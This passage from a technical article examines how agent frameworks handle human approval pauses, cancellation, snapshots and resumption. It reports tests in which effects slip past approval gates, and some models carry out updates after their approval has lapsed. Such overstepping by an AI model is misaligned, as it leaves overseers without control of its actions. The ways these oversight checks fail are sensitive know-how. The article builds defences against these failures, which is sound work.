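A supplier's website or a payment provider usually offers neither old versions of its data nor a way to undo changes. A snapshot can therefore record only what the agents last read from such a service and when they read it.

*CoAgent* uses this approach for state that it can't copy, such as the list of programs running on a server. It reads the list after every change an agent makes, stores the result, and gives later readers the stored version that fits their place in the order. This works only for changes that go through CoAgent. If the supplier sells stock to another customer, for example, CoAgent doesn't take a new reading.

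Suppose C saw at 13:52 that the supplier had 140 headsets, and B saw at 13:58 that the company's account held 6,000 euros. The officer interrupts the run at 14:02. Both readings may have been correct, but the snapshot can't show that they were ever true at the same time, or that either is still true. For each reading, the snapshot should store the exact request, the answer, the time, the agent that made the request and any version number from the service.

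If both services had version numbers, the review tool could use the same method as for shared memory. It would read both services twice, and if neither version number had changed, both answers were true at the moment between the two passes. Without version numbers, getting the same answers twice is weaker evidence, because the stock could have fallen and risen again in between.

The tool can also read the source again when the review starts, but it should show the new result separately: "C relied on 140 headsets, read at 13:52. The supplier's website showed 90 at 14:03." The officer can use the original figure to understand C's proposal and the new one to judge whether the order is still possible.

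A snapshot may not show the outcome of an action if nobody has confirmed it. The system in *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) keeps such an action marked as "unknown" after a restart. It can check the outcome only if the provider offers a receipt that the system can look up. Otherwise, the officer has to ask the provider directly or decide without knowing the outcome.

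## Effects that occur while a person is reviewing

A sound snapshot is of limited use if the agents can still spend money while the officer reads it. The first section gave the example of a deposit that one branch pays while another waits for approval. This can happen because an approval request usually stops only the branch that made it. Suppose A and B work in the same superstep, and the officer wants to approve the plan before anyone pays a new supplier:

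1. At 14:02:00, B requests approval for an order of 2,500 euros. The request includes the line "Nothing paid to this supplier yet". B's branch stops.
2. At 14:02:03, A's branch, which is still running, pays the supplier a deposit of 500 euros.
3. At 14:02:04, A's step ends, and the orchestrator shows the officer B's request.
4. At 14:10, the officer rejects the order.

The line was true when B wrote it but no longer true when the officer read it. The rejection stops the order but doesn't recover the 500 euros.

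### Output commit

Crash-recovery researchers have long faced a similar problem. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems* (2002), Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues note that a printer can't take back a printed character and a cash machine can't recover the money it has paid out. They treat the outside world as a special process that receives messages but cannot roll back.

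This leads to the output commit problem. Before a system sends output to the outside world, it must ensure that it can recover the state that produced the output, whatever fails later. Otherwise, a restart could return the system to a point before the cash machine paid out, with no record of the payment. A system that relies on coordinated checkpoints must complete one before each output, and Elnozahy and colleagues consider this delay the method's main disadvantage.

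A review needs a stricter rule than crash recovery, where the system releases output as soon as it has saved enough state. The officer may decide that the output should never go out, so a gated effect has to wait for that decision.

The orchestrator should also save the officer's answer durably before acting on it, because the system may not be able to get that answer again. Crash recovery usually handles inputs this way. If the orchestrator pays first and saves the approval afterwards, a crash in between leaves a payment with no record of approval.

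### What a stop should guarantee

Khan's tests of six frameworks, mentioned in the first section, date from July 2026 and checked whether the frameworks keep effects back in this way. *Stop Means Stop* breaks the expectation down into four clauses:

- **Approval.** No gated effect of the run occurs between the pause and the decision.
- **Rejection.** A rejected effect never occurs.
- **Resuming.** Each effect occurs at most once (a later section covers duplicates).
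- **Cancellation and timeout.** Once the caller has learned that the run has stopped, no further effect of the run occurs.

The clauses don't require that anyone ever decides, so a run that waits forever satisfies all of them.

Khan defined in advance what would count as a violation of each clause. The test workflows wrote a line to a log instead of sending a payment. Every result was the same in at least three separate environments.

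| Framework | Effect in another branch during an approval pause | Effect after cancellation | Effect after a timeout |
|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.7 | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows (core 0.14.23) | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework 1.10.0 | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.17.7 | Yes | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | No |
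| CrewAI 1.15.1 | Offers no approval before an action | Yes, if the tool runs on a worker thread | Yes, but the caller learns of the timeout only afterwards |
| LangGraph.js 1.4.7 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The five frameworks with an approval step schedule their work in four ways, including supersteps, events and parallel tool calls within one model response. A bug in a single scheduler therefore can't explain the first column. CrewAI collects a person's feedback only after a tool has run, so it has no approval pause during which an effect could occur.

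### Why the other branch keeps going

Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows to find out which effects occur during a pause. Each had three to eight steps, one approval request in a random place, and one to three steps with an effect.

| Position of the effect | Occurred during the pause |
|---|---|
| Another branch, same superstep as the request | 577 of 577 |
| Another branch, later superstep | 0 of 331 |
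| Behind the request, on the same branch | 0 of 363 |

The pattern has no exceptions and follows from how LangGraph works. The request stops only its own step. LangGraph lets the other steps in that superstep finish but doesn't start the next superstep. An effect therefore occurs during the pause if and only if LangGraph had scheduled it in the same superstep as the request.

The officer can't prevent this by answering quickly, because the effect occurs before the framework returns control to the program that could pass on an answer. In one test, Khan replaced the log entry with a real web request, which reached its destination 512 milliseconds before a scripted rejection. Saving checkpoints more often doesn't help either, because a checkpoint records the effect but doesn't prevent it.

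A framework that doesn't use LangGraph's rounds can have the same gap. Khan ran the tests on Temporal, the service that rebuilds a program's state from its event history. While one branch waited for a person's decision, the other carried out its effect, and the workflow still reported its status as "awaiting decision". A review page could therefore show the run as waiting while money was leaving the account. Temporal did prevent duplicates after a restart, as designed. Khan doesn't count the late effect as a violation of Temporal's guarantees, because its documentation never suggests that waiting in one branch stops the others.

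### After "cancelled" and "timed out"

An officer who sees something alarming may cancel the run instead of answering the request. In all five Python frameworks, a cancelled tool could still carry out its effect if it was running on a worker thread, a separate thread for code that blocks while it waits. Cancelling stops the program from waiting for the thread, but the thread keeps running. A tool that was about to send a payment will still send it after the screen shows "cancelled".

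Whether a tool stops when cancelled can depend on how its developer wrote it. In three of the Python frameworks, Khan also tested tools written as asynchronous code, which gives up control whenever it waits. These tools stopped cleanly. In LangGraph.js, even asynchronous tools kept going, because JavaScript has no way to interrupt a promise, its term for an operation that will deliver a result later. Temporal delivers a cancellation only to tools that regularly report that they are still working. A tool that sent these reports stopped, while one that didn't completed its effect.

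Timeouts varied more:

- LangGraph and Microsoft's framework had no time limit for a whole run in the tested versions. Khan used the programming language's own time limit, and the effect occurred after the program had reported a timeout.
- CrewAI reported the timeout only when the late work had finished and its effect had occurred, so the caller also waited past the deadline.
- OpenAI's SDK refused to set a time limit on a tool that it couldn't cancel. This is inconvenient for the developer, but it prevents a false report.

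These failures also happen outside the laboratory. Khan found public reports of a LangGraph subgraph that ignored a cancellation and of a LlamaIndex step that continued to completion after its run was cancelled or timed out. A review tool should therefore treat the outcome of a cancelled payment as unknown until the provider confirms it.

### How often this matters

The gap in approvals matters only if an effect runs in parallel with an approval request. This can happen when a developer has built parallel branches or a model's response includes several tool calls.

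Khan measured how often models request an action with consequences in parallel with a harmless lookup. In ten tasks written for the purpose, the share of runs in which this happened ranged from 14 percent with GPT-4o to none with DeepSeek V4-flash. Khan then ran four models on the three tasks most likely to cause trouble, connecting them to a LangGraph workflow with an approval request in one branch and the action in another. The models made the parallel request in 215 of 1,200 runs, and in all 215 the action occurred while the workflow was paused for approval.

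Those tasks were designed to provoke the problem. In more natural tasks, models mostly requested writes one at a time. Khan used τ-bench, a set of simulated customer service conversations about shopping and flights, and recorded 431 model responses with tool calls. Of these, 71 contained a write, such as a refund or a changed booking, and none of the 71 also contained a lookup. Claude never requested two writes in one response, while GPT-4o did so in 9 of its 52 responses with a write.

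The task seems to matter as much as the model. When Khan gave GPT-4o five jobs that each consisted of two independent actions, such as deploying software and notifying the team, the model requested both actions in a single response in all 500 runs. Such jobs aren't unusual, since 45 of the 115 shopping tasks and 15 of the 50 flight tasks in τ-bench need at least two writes.

GPT-4o is an old model, and newer ones may batch their actions more or less often. Khan also found no public report of an effect that occurred in another branch during an approval pause. Such effects may be rare, or the people affected may not have noticed them. For a team of agents, I expect the developer's own parallel branches to be a larger risk than the model's batching, since they run in parallel every time, however often the model batches its actions.

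### Did anyone promise that everything would stop?

A framework developer could reply that an approval pause isn't meant to stop other branches. According to an answer in the LangChain forum thread *What is the situation of supersteps in a graph containing interrupted subgraph*, it is "by design" that all ready steps run in parallel and synchronise only at the end of the superstep. Stopping everything would also be wasteful. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) proposes a tool interface in which an agent continues with other tasks while one call waits for approval, so that a single risky action doesn't block the whole session.

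The design of the tests supports this reply. The effect that occurs during the pause has no approval request of its own, because the request is in the neighbouring branch. Khan argues that someone who writes "require approval before issuing a refund" means that the refund should wait. But a refund placed behind its own approval request did wait in LangGraph, as the 0 of 363 result shows. An action like A's deposit, which the officer meant to cover with a request in another branch, did not wait.

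However, the documentation gives the impression that one request covers the whole run. LangChain tells developers that interrupts "pause graph execution" and that the graph then waits indefinitely, but doesn't mention that other steps in the same superstep will finish first. Khan found no such warning in any framework's documentation. Even people who answer questions about LangGraph can oversimplify how interrupts work. In *How to partially stop the langgraph workflow*, a user complains that an interrupt stops the whole graph, and the first detailed answer agrees that one step can't pause while the rest of the run continues. Only a later answer, based on a test, adds that a step already scheduled in the same superstep still runs.

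So the schedulers behave reasonably, but the descriptions are misleading. An officer can't be expected to know which branches share a superstep. If the approval screen implies that the run has stopped, either the run should hold its gated effects or the screen should list what can still happen.

### Putting the effect behind the decision

The easiest fix is for the developer to move A's deposit to a later superstep than B's request, so that LangGraph won't start the deposit during the pause.

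That alone isn't enough, though, because a rejection also resumes the run. In the forum test, the independent step that had been waiting ran once the run resumed, so A would pay the deposit even if the officer rejected the plan. The deposit step has to come after the approval step and run only if the officer approved.

LangChain recommends putting side effects after the interrupt or in separate steps. Putting them after the interrupt works, but a separate step gives no protection if it runs in the same superstep as the request for review.

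Reordering is harder if a model chooses the tools, because the developer doesn't know in advance which calls will share a response. One option is to run only one call per response, as τ-bench's own agent does by dropping all but the first, but this delays harmless lookups too. It usually seems better to put an approval request inside every tool that can do lasting damage, so that each damaging action waits for its own decision while lookups can continue. *Agent-First Tool API* takes this approach by making approval part of the software that runs the tools.

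None of this helps with a worker thread that outlives a cancellation.

### A gate that every effect must pass

Khan argues that if branches run in parallel and an approval request stops only its own branch, there are three possibilities. The other branches' effects wait until the request is settled, they occur during the pause, or each effect has to get permission from something that doesn't depend on the schedule. The third option keeps the branches parallel. A framework could build it in, but Khan built it as a separate program called SoundGate, which works with any framework:

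1. Before a tool acts, it submits the effect to the gate, with the run's identifier, a key that identifies the effect and a note on whether it needs approval.
2. The gate refuses the effect if someone has cancelled the run, if it has already released the same effect, or if the officer has rejected it.
3. Otherwise, the gate holds an effect that needs approval and releases any other.
4. The tool acts only after a release.

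In the example, the framework still lets A's branch run during the pause, but the branch gets only as far as submitting the deposit. The officer sees two held payments and can reject both. If the officer cancels the run instead, a surviving worker thread can finish its calculation, but the gate blocks its payment. Lookups don't go through the gate, so the agents can keep working. They may plan with information that the decision will make obsolete, but any gated effects of those plans must also wait.

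The gate blocked every violation Khan found in the six frameworks. When the 1,200 runs with live models sent their actions through the gate, no violations occurred during the pause. The gate also held back A's counterpart in the Temporal test.

The added delay is small:

| Measurement | Typical added time per effect |
|---|---|
| Gate on the same machine, records in memory | 0.05 ms |
| Gate on the same machine, records written to disk before each answer | 7 to 11 ms |
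| Writes in 20 τ-bench conversations, approved immediately | 1.1 ms |

The τ-bench conversations took 30 to 40 seconds each, and the gate released all 20 legitimate writes. With many clients at once, the version that writes to disk handled about 12,000 effects per second, far more than a team of agents needs.

Connecting a tool to the gate takes only 22 lines of Python, but integration takes more effort than that because someone also has to find every tool in the system that can change something.

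The gate can't recall an effect it has released, so cancelling a run just after approving a payment may be too late. If the gate is down, no effect can go out. If it restarts during the review, it loses the effects it was holding. This is safe because it hadn't released them, but the tools have to submit them again. If the officer never answers, the effect waits forever unless the developer adds a time limit. In Khan's version, a separate program rejects the effect when the time is up, and approving it later doesn't release it.

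### No way around the gate

All these results require every effect to go through the gate, a condition security engineers call complete mediation. If a developer forgets to connect a payment tool, it will still make payments during the pause, and nobody will get a warning. A program that searches the code for unconnected tools finds some of them, but it misses calls that the code builds at run time and calls inside third-party libraries.

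The operating system can enforce the condition more reliably. Khan restricted the tools' network access so that they could reach only the gate. If the developer forgets to connect a payment tool to the gate, the tool fails with an error the first time it tries to reach the provider, so the developer will notice. But connected tools can't reach the provider either, so a program outside the restriction has to send each released payment.

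Network restrictions don't cover effects that travel through shared files or between programs on the same machine. If agent C writes "approved" to a file that a payment program reads every minute, that program sends the money without any network request from C. Khan prevented these effects with a second set of operating system rules, which let the tool write files only in its assigned folder. That folder must not be one that a payment program reads.

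### What has changed since July

LangGraph has had many releases since the version Khan tested. The forum test found the same behaviour in version 1.2.9, and LangChain had reached version 1.2.24 by 20 November 2026. For version 1.2.23, released a day earlier, Releasebot's *LangGraph Updates & Release Notes* (2026) lists changes to the state passed to tools and to some false warnings, but none to effects during a pause.

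Since version 1.4.6, the approval component in LangChain's agent package can raise a separate request for each tool call that needs approval. LangChain recommends this for new agents and plans to make it the default in the next major release. Separate requests make it easier to approve one payment and reject another, but a tool that the developer hasn't marked as needing approval still has no request of its own.

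Developers can check their own version of any of the six frameworks in an afternoon, since the tests need no model. The simplest test has two parallel branches, one that asks for approval and one that writes the time to a file. If the file has an entry before anyone has answered, the pause doesn't stop the other branch.

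## What the reviewer sees and what an approval covers

While a gate holds back B's order, the officer can take time to decide. The officer needs a description of the run that doesn't change during the review, and the orchestrator needs an exact definition of what clicking "approve" permits.

### The review record

The orchestrator can build this description, a review record, from the snapshot. Here is one for the three-agent example, in which B drafts an order for headsets while C finds that the price has gone up.

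| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Snapshot | S-117; interrupt at 14:01:10, last agent stopped at 14:02:05; previous snapshot S-116 |
| Reason | Rule "ask before paying more than 1,000 euros" |
| Agent A | After event 2; holds 2,000 euros; idle |
| Agent B | After event 3; holds 4,000 euros; stopped before placing an order |
| Agent C | After event 6; holds 5,000 euros; waiting for a tool |
| Messages in flight | C to B, sent 14:01:40: "The price is now 29 euros." |
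| Calls in flight | C's stock query, sent 14:02:01; it only reads |
| Pending approval | B: order 100 headsets from supplier 207 at 25 euros each, total 2,500 euros |
| Outside values | Price 25 euros, read by C at 13:50 and used in B's order; price 29 euros, read by C at 14:01; stock 140, read by C at 13:52 |
| Not covered | The supplier's system, the company's bank account, files outside the agents' workspace |

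B has enough money even at the new price, but an officer who saw only the pending approval would miss C's correction, which hasn't reached B.

An agent's position is the number of events it has completed. A tool can use it to test whether the states are consistent and to find the matching place in each log. The last row should always appear, even if it contains only "nothing known", because without it the screen looks the same whether the snapshot covers everything or leaves out half the system.

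Frameworks supply part of such a record. The snapshot object in LangChain's LangGraph includes a creation time along with the checkpoint contents described earlier. The developer has to add the times of outside readings and the list of what the snapshot doesn't cover.

### Why a summary has to point back to the record

A record of fifty agents could run to dozens of pages, so the officer may want a summary written by a language model. For the record above, the model could easily write "B wants to order 100 headsets for 2,500 euros and has enough money." This summary is true but omits the price correction.

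Each statement in the summary should therefore link to the entry behind it. The officer can then follow "25 euros each" to its entry in the outside values and see the newer reading next to it. Links don't show what a summary omits, so the tool should always display the exact pending action, any messages in flight to the agent that proposed it, and the list of what isn't covered. The tool should copy amounts and recipients from the record instead of having the model retype them. The model should summarize the stored record, since a summary of the live system would again mix states from different moments.

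A long record can also hide what several actions add up to. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that an action can be acceptable on its own and still complete something the user has forbidden. Suppose the company allows 5,000 euros per supplier, and the officer has already approved orders of 1,800 and 1,500 euros from supplier 207. B's order for 2,500 euros would bring the total to 5,800. The log contains all three amounts, but a reviewer would notice the problem only by adding them up. The paper proposes organising the review around the consequence of the pending action, with claims that the reviewer can check.

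### Tying an approval to exact content

If the officer approves a step called "place order", the approval covers whatever that step does when it runs. The orchestrator can limit it to what the officer read:

1. It writes out the proposed action in full, in a standard form, so that the same action always produces the same text.
2. It computes a hash of that text, a short code that in practice changes whenever the text does.
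3. It stores the officer's decision with the hash and the snapshot identifier, S-117.
4. Just before sending the order, it computes the hash of the actual request and sends it only if the two match.

If B looks up the price again and changes the total to 2,900 euros, the hash no longer matches and B has to ask again.

Payment law has a similar rule called dynamic linking. *Security Measures for the Application of Strong Customer Authentication* requires that the payer be made aware of the amount and the payee, that the authentication code be specific to both, and that any change to either invalidate the code. For a batch of payments, the code is specific to the total and the named payees, which would also suit an officer who approves several orders at once. But an order needs more fields than a payment, because a code tied only to amount and payee would still be valid if B bought 50 headsets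 for the same 2,500 euros.

The hash covers the order but not the circumstances that made it reasonable. Lecture slides from UT Austin add such circumstances to the approval as preconditions. In their example, a person approves publishing a make-up quiz for one student. The approval lists the quiz, the student, the times and a hash of the questions, and it is valid only if the quiz is still unpublished and nobody has attempted it. For B's order, the preconditions could be a price of at most 25 euros, a balance of at least 2,500 and no other payment to supplier 207 since the snapshot.

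It seems better to use the preconditions to decide whether an approval still holds, and the snapshot identifier as evidence of what the officer read. If any change to the snapshot cancelled the approval, a new comment in C's notes would cancel the headset order. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* tested this rule, which prevented unsafe actions but also blocked harmless ones.

### The same call can have a different effect

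Even an unchanged request can do more than the officer expected. Suppose B asks to "pay all open invoices from supplier 207". Two invoices are open when the officer approves and three when the call runs. *Approve the Effect, Not the Tool Call* calls this problem stale consent. It tested 1,377 actions that language models proposed in four simulated settings. In 7.8 percent of cases, approvals of the tool, the session or the arguments let through a broader, unsafe effect. The paper's system, EffectGuard, does a trial run to find out what the action would change, and the user approves that effect. Just before execution, EffectGuard checks that the effect is still within what the user approved. It let through no unsafe effects and blocked no harmless ones. Stale consent was much more common with tools that accept open-ended references, such as "all open invoices", than with tools that require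 specific items. Developers can therefore avoid much of the problem by having B list the invoice numbers.

A database can also make changes that nobody requested. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions*, someone approves marking an invoice as paid, and the database automatically adds a notification. The call reports success, although the person hadn't approved the notification. The paper's system, EffectMatch, makes the change in a transaction that it holds open, compares the result with the approval, and undoes everything if they differ. On 206 public business tasks, it preserved every correct execution and prevented every incorrect one the researchers tested. If a remote service can't hold a change open, EffectMatch can only report the difference afterwards and stop later steps from building on the result.

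### "What you approve is what executes"

In many coding agents, the agent itself writes the text of the approval request. Weng (2026), in *What You Approve Is What Executes*, proposes taking that job away from it. A separate program, the mediator, works as follows:

1. It intercepts the real command before it runs.
2. It unpacks the command and reads any local script that the command would start.
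3. It displays the consequences it finds, such as deleting data or contacting another machine. The agent's own description appears only as untrusted text.
4. If it can't work out what a command does, it marks the command as uninspectable rather than safe.
5. It ties the approval to a hash of the exact command and refuses any other.

Weng tested the analysis on two public collections of commands, one of which contains 1,330 risky uses of ordinary programs. The mediator flagged 90.0 percent of these, 405 with a specific warning and 792 as uninspectable. It let the rest through without a prompt, and all of them used programs on its list of trusted tools.

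The other collection has 28,798 examples of normal use. The mediator asked for approval in 95.9 percent of them and marked 87.0 percent of the commands as uninspectable, mostly because the program wasn't on the trusted list. A longer list would mean fewer requests but more risky commands passing unnoticed. Weng concludes that a mediator that examines only the commands can't avoid this trade-off. At the current setting, people would probably start approving requests without reading them.

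The hash check blocked all three commands that Weng swapped after approval. Weng describes this as a demonstration that the mechanism works, not a measurement. Weng assumes that no action can bypass the mediator and that the agent can't alter or answer the approval screen, but the prototype implements neither protection. Weng also didn't test whether people understand what the mediator shows them.

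A finance team should have an easier time than these results suggest. A payment call has named fields for supplier, quantity and price, so a program can display it accurately without interpreting a shell command.

### What changes while the officer reads

Programmers call the interval between checking something and relying on it the time-of-check to time-of-use gap. In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 agent tasks in banking, travel and office work. In 56 of them, an early step read something that a later step assumed was unchanged.

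They tried three defences with GPT-4o. Rewriting the user's request reduced the number of plans with such a gap only from 55 to 53. A monitor that looked for risky pairs of tool calls detected 25 percent of the cases in the reference plans and 14 percent in the agent's own plans. Merging two calls into one shortened the gap most. With all three defences, the average gap fell from 1.77 to 0.08 seconds, and the share of runs containing a gap fell from 12 to 8 percent.

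A human review stretches the gap between the officer's reading and the payment to minutes or hours, and no tool can combine the two into a single step. LangChain's documentation for LangGraph warns developers not to assume that what was true before a long interrupt is still true, and advises them to read prices, stock and policies again before the step that changes something.

A simple calculation shows how quickly a record goes out of date. Suppose an order depends on ten outside values, each of which changes on average once every 20 hours, independently and at random times. Together they change on average once every two hours. The chance that none of them changes during a review of *t* hours is e^(−10*t*/20):

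| Length of review | Chance that nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 8 minutes | 94% |
| 30 minutes | 78% |
| 2 hours | 37% |
| 8 hours | 2% |

After a two-hour review, at least one of the ten values has changed in 63 percent of cases. If only three of them matter for the order, the chance that none of those three has changed is 74 percent, which is another reason to list specific preconditions. Real values change less randomly than this. If the supplier updates all its prices at midnight, an afternoon review is much safer than the table shows, and an overnight one is almost certain to be out of date.

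### Checking again before acting

The orchestrator can reread the ten values after the officer approves. If it places the order one second after rereading them, the chance that any of them changes in that second is about 1 in 7,200.

By default, many agent tools don't read outside state again before they run an approved call. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) found that neither LangChain's approval component nor the coding framework OpenHands does. OpenAI's Agents SDK ties a decision to the call's identifier and arguments, which would catch a change to the order but not a change in the supplier's price.

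In a test, Santos-Grueiro changed the approval or the conditions behind it while LangChain agents were waiting to update support tickets. All 28 updates went through even though their approval was no longer valid. Adding a check just before each update blocked all 28.

Telling the agents about a change helps, but it isn't enough. In another test, the agents were instructed to act only while their approval and its conditions still held. When something changed and they weren't notified, GPT-5.6 Sol went ahead in 25 of 36 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30. With a notice, these figures fell to 1 and 0. A much smaller Qwen model still went ahead in 15 runs, down from 26, mostly because it sent the update before the notice could arrive. A change can always come after the agent last checks, so the software that carries out the action should make the final check.

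The orchestrator also has to compare the new values with the ones the plan was based on. *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans* (Chen, Wang and Brinton, 2026) describes an agent that has the latest information but follows a plan made from older information. In the headset example, the orchestrator could read the price again, get 29 euros, find that C's note also contains 29, and conclude that everything is up to date, even though B's order is based on 25. The paper's system, PlanFence, stores with each plan the versions of the information it was based on and checks those versions just before acting. In 30 runs with five agents, a requirement changed after the planning step. Agents that only refreshed their information acted on the outdated plan every time, while PlanFence had the plan redone and completed all 30 runs correctly. On simulated mobile connections, checking took between 143 and 237 milliseconds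 per action.

A small gap remains between the last reading and the action. *HGC* (2026) narrows it by checking the approval and any unresolved holds immediately before sending a request. To close the gap, the service that carries out the action has to do the check in the same indivisible step. For example, if the supplier's system accepts a maximum price, B's order can include "at most 25 euros each", and the system will refuse the order if the price has risen above that.

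### Holding the resources instead

The alternative to checking again is to stop the values from changing. The supplier could reserve 100 headsets for two hours at 25 euros each, and A could set aside the money. The officer's decision is then sure to be usable if it comes within those two hours.

| | Holding | Checking again |
|---|---|---|
| During the review | Nobody else can use the headsets or the money | Everyone can carry on |
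| If the officer takes too long | The reservation expires | The values are more likely to have changed |
| After approval | The order goes through as reviewed | The officer may have to review it again |
| Requirement | The supplier must offer reservations | The orchestrator must be able to read the values |

Checking again seems the better default, because most services don't offer reservations, and holding stock and money would tie them up if someone forgot the review. Holding makes sense for a few scarce things that the company controls, such as the budget for this order.

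Permission to act can also have a time limit. In Santos-Grueiro's design, one service confirms the approval and issues a single-use permission, which the service that makes the change then uses. If someone withdraws the approval in between, the permission still works until it expires, so the time limit should be short. In tests on cloud machines, a limit of 300 milliseconds was enough for at least 99.69 percent of requests when each concerned a different record. The checks added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took about 50 milliseconds.

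Longer limits didn't help when 16 requests concerned the same record. Only one succeeded, because each permission was tied to the record's current version and the first change created a new version. Similarly, if an officer approved 16 orders against one version of a shared budget, only the first would go through. Each approval could instead require that the budget still has enough money for its order.

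### When the reviewer edits the state

The officer may want to correct something rather than approve or reject it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) lists editing as a third option in LangChain's approval requests.

The safest thing to edit is an action that hasn't happened yet. If the officer reduces B's order to 80 headsets, the edit creates a new action with a new hash, and the approval should cover only that version. B's conversation should also show the change. Otherwise B may order the 20 missing headsets.

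An edit can also go wrong for technical reasons. In LangGraph, editing the shared state creates a new checkpoint and leaves the original intact. But LangChain notes that edits pass through the same reducers as an agent's writes. If the reducer for the list of orders appends new entries, the officer's corrected order is added after the old one instead of replacing it, and B could place both orders.

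Editing a past action is riskier. Suppose that in the two-agent example, B has already received A's 3,000 euros, but the officer thinks 2,000 would have been enough and changes the transfer in A's state.

| | A holds | B holds | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | 7,000 | 4,000 | 11,000 |
| After the edit to A | 8,000 | 4,000 | 12,000 |
| After a correcting message instead | 8,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |
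| After a return and a new transfer instead | 8,000 | 3,000 | 11,000 |

The snapshot was consistent until the officer changed it. B's records now show that it received 3,000 euros, which nobody sent, and A's records show that it sent 2,000, which never arrived. If the run continues, the extra 1,000 euros will stay in the agents' books.

The officer can instead leave A's history unchanged and have B send 1,000 euros back. This correcting message is an ordinary new event, so the state stays consistent and both agents can see what happened. Both agents also keep the work they have done since the transfer, although B may need to revise plans that relied on the larger amount.

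The other remedy is to roll the system back to a consistent state before the transfer and have A send 2,000 this time. This suits a mistake that has shaped most of the later work. However, B loses all its work since receiving the money, and any agent that B has influenced since then must be rolled back too. The latest checkpoint before the transfer may also be unsuitable. *Recoverability as a System Primitive for Long-Horizon AI Agents* (Zhang and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a document whose newest saved version failed a required check, while an older version passed.

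The officer can safely change the transfer before B receives it, as long as the tool changes both A's state and the message in flight. A then holds 8,000 euros, B holds 1,000 and 2,000 are on the way. Vector clocks can show whether it is too late to make this change. The transfer is A's first event, so if any other agent's list has a 1 or more for A, that agent's state may already depend on the transfer. The lists can miss influence through shared files, so a review tool should block direct edits to past events by default and offer to draft a correcting message.

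## Continuing, rejecting or going back after the review

Once the officer has decided, the orchestrator has to start the agents again. If their programs are still in memory, it delivers the waiting messages and the agents continue. If the programs ended during the review, it has to rebuild the agents from what it saved. Depending on how it rebuilds them, the agents may repeat work they did before the pause.

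### Three ways to restart a paused step

Suppose that in a single step, B pays the supplier a deposit of 500 euros, asks the officer to approve the order for 2,500 euros, and places the order. The officer approves.

| Where the step continues | What happens after the approval | Deposits paid |
|---|---|---|
| At the exact point | B receives the answer and places the order | 1 |
| At its start | B pays the deposit again, reaches the question, receives the answer and places the order | 2 |
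| At its start, with a log of results | The orchestrator supplies the recorded reply to the first payment, and B places the order | 1 |

Continuing from the exact point where the system paused requires a copy of the program's memory, like those made by DMTCP or DeltaBox. Most agent frameworks save less than that.

After an interrupt, LangGraph resumes from the start of the step that was interrupted, and LangChain warns that any code before the interrupt runs again. If B pays a deposit and then asks three questions in turn within one step, the step starts four times and B pays four deposits. A step that calls a subgraph also restarts after the subgraph pauses, so a subagent's question can cause its parent to repeat a payment.

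The simplest remedy is to put the deposit in its own step, before the step that asks for approval. If an outside system handles both the approval and the order, LangChain recommends submitting the job and saving its identifier in one step, then pausing in the next. After the pause, the graph looks up the job's status instead of resubmitting the job.

Temporal replays a log. Replay assumes that the system can identify every event that might turn out differently and record enough to repeat it. Elnozahy and colleagues call this assumption piecewise determinism.

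Logging a model response too late can also force other agents to go back. Suppose B's model chooses supplier 207, B tells A, and B's machine fails before the choice reaches the log. When B runs again, the model may choose supplier 311. A's state then depends on a message that B never sent in the new history, so A has to go back too. To prevent this, the orchestrator can log each model response before any other agent sees its consequences.

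### Six properties of a correct resume

Khan (2026), in *Resume Means Resume*, tested how five frameworks continue after interrupts, crashes and restores. The study first defines six properties:

1. The run continues from the last saved state.
2. No effect occurs twice in the same branch of the run.
3. If someone goes back to a question and deliberately gives a different answer, the new branch follows the new answer.
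4. The framework refuses to save state that breaks the developer's rules for it.
5. Each question accepts one answer, and a repeated delivery of that answer has no effect.
6. Two recoveries from the same saved log skip and repeat the same steps.

A framework that never resumed anything would satisfy all six properties, so Khan also requires that a run can eventually finish. An exhaustive computer check of a formal model, with up to 7.4 million states, showed that one system can satisfy all six.

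The main tests need no language model. They use small programs that pause, crash and resume in each framework. The tests count effects in a separate record, because a framework's own state may not show that an effect happened twice. The framework versions were current in July 2026.

| Framework | What worked | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.9 | Completed steps did not repeat after an interrupt | Repeated completed work after a crash, ignored a changed answer, saved invalid state, and let simultaneous answers use one approval several times |
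| LlamaIndex Workflows 2.22.2 | All five properties tested, if one step asks and another receives the answer | With the function `wait_for_event`, code before the question ran again, as the documentation warns |
| CrewAI 1.15.2 | None of the properties tested | Repeated completed work after a restore, although the documentation rules this out for checkpoints |
| pydantic-graph 1.107.1 | No effect occurred twice | Could not resume after a crash inside a step |
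| AutoGen AgentChat 0.7.5 | Restoring repeated nothing, and altered state caused an error | Nothing in the few properties tested |

No two frameworks behaved alike. A developer who moves a payment workflow from one to another may therefore introduce double payments without any warning.

### Completed work that runs again

LangGraph is meant to reuse the stored results of completed steps. It did so after an interrupt but not after a crash. Khan used a two-step task, during which LangGraph writes to storage five times, and killed the program after a different write in each run. In all four runs that were incomplete when killed, LangGraph repeated work that had already finished.

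When a run crashed while waiting for a person in LangGraph, LlamaIndex Workflows or pydantic-graph, the pending question survived, earlier effects did not repeat, and the approved effect occurred once. Crashes are dangerous when they happen while the agents are working, before or after the review.

CrewAI's duplicate was harder to spot. In one test, the first step finished and the second crashed. On restore, CrewAI rebuilt the state from its initial values and ran the first step again, so a counter in the saved state ended at the correct value of 11. The separate record showed that the first step's effect had occurred twice. If that step had charged a card, the card would have been charged twice, but an officer reading the state would see only one charge.

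### A changed answer and an invalid state

Suppose the officer approves an order for 100 headsets, then goes back to the saved question and changes the number to 80. In Khan's test of this, LangGraph saved the second answer but acted on the first. With live Claude models, this happened in all 80 runs, and the tool ran again with the old value, so the officer would end up with two orders for 100 headsets.

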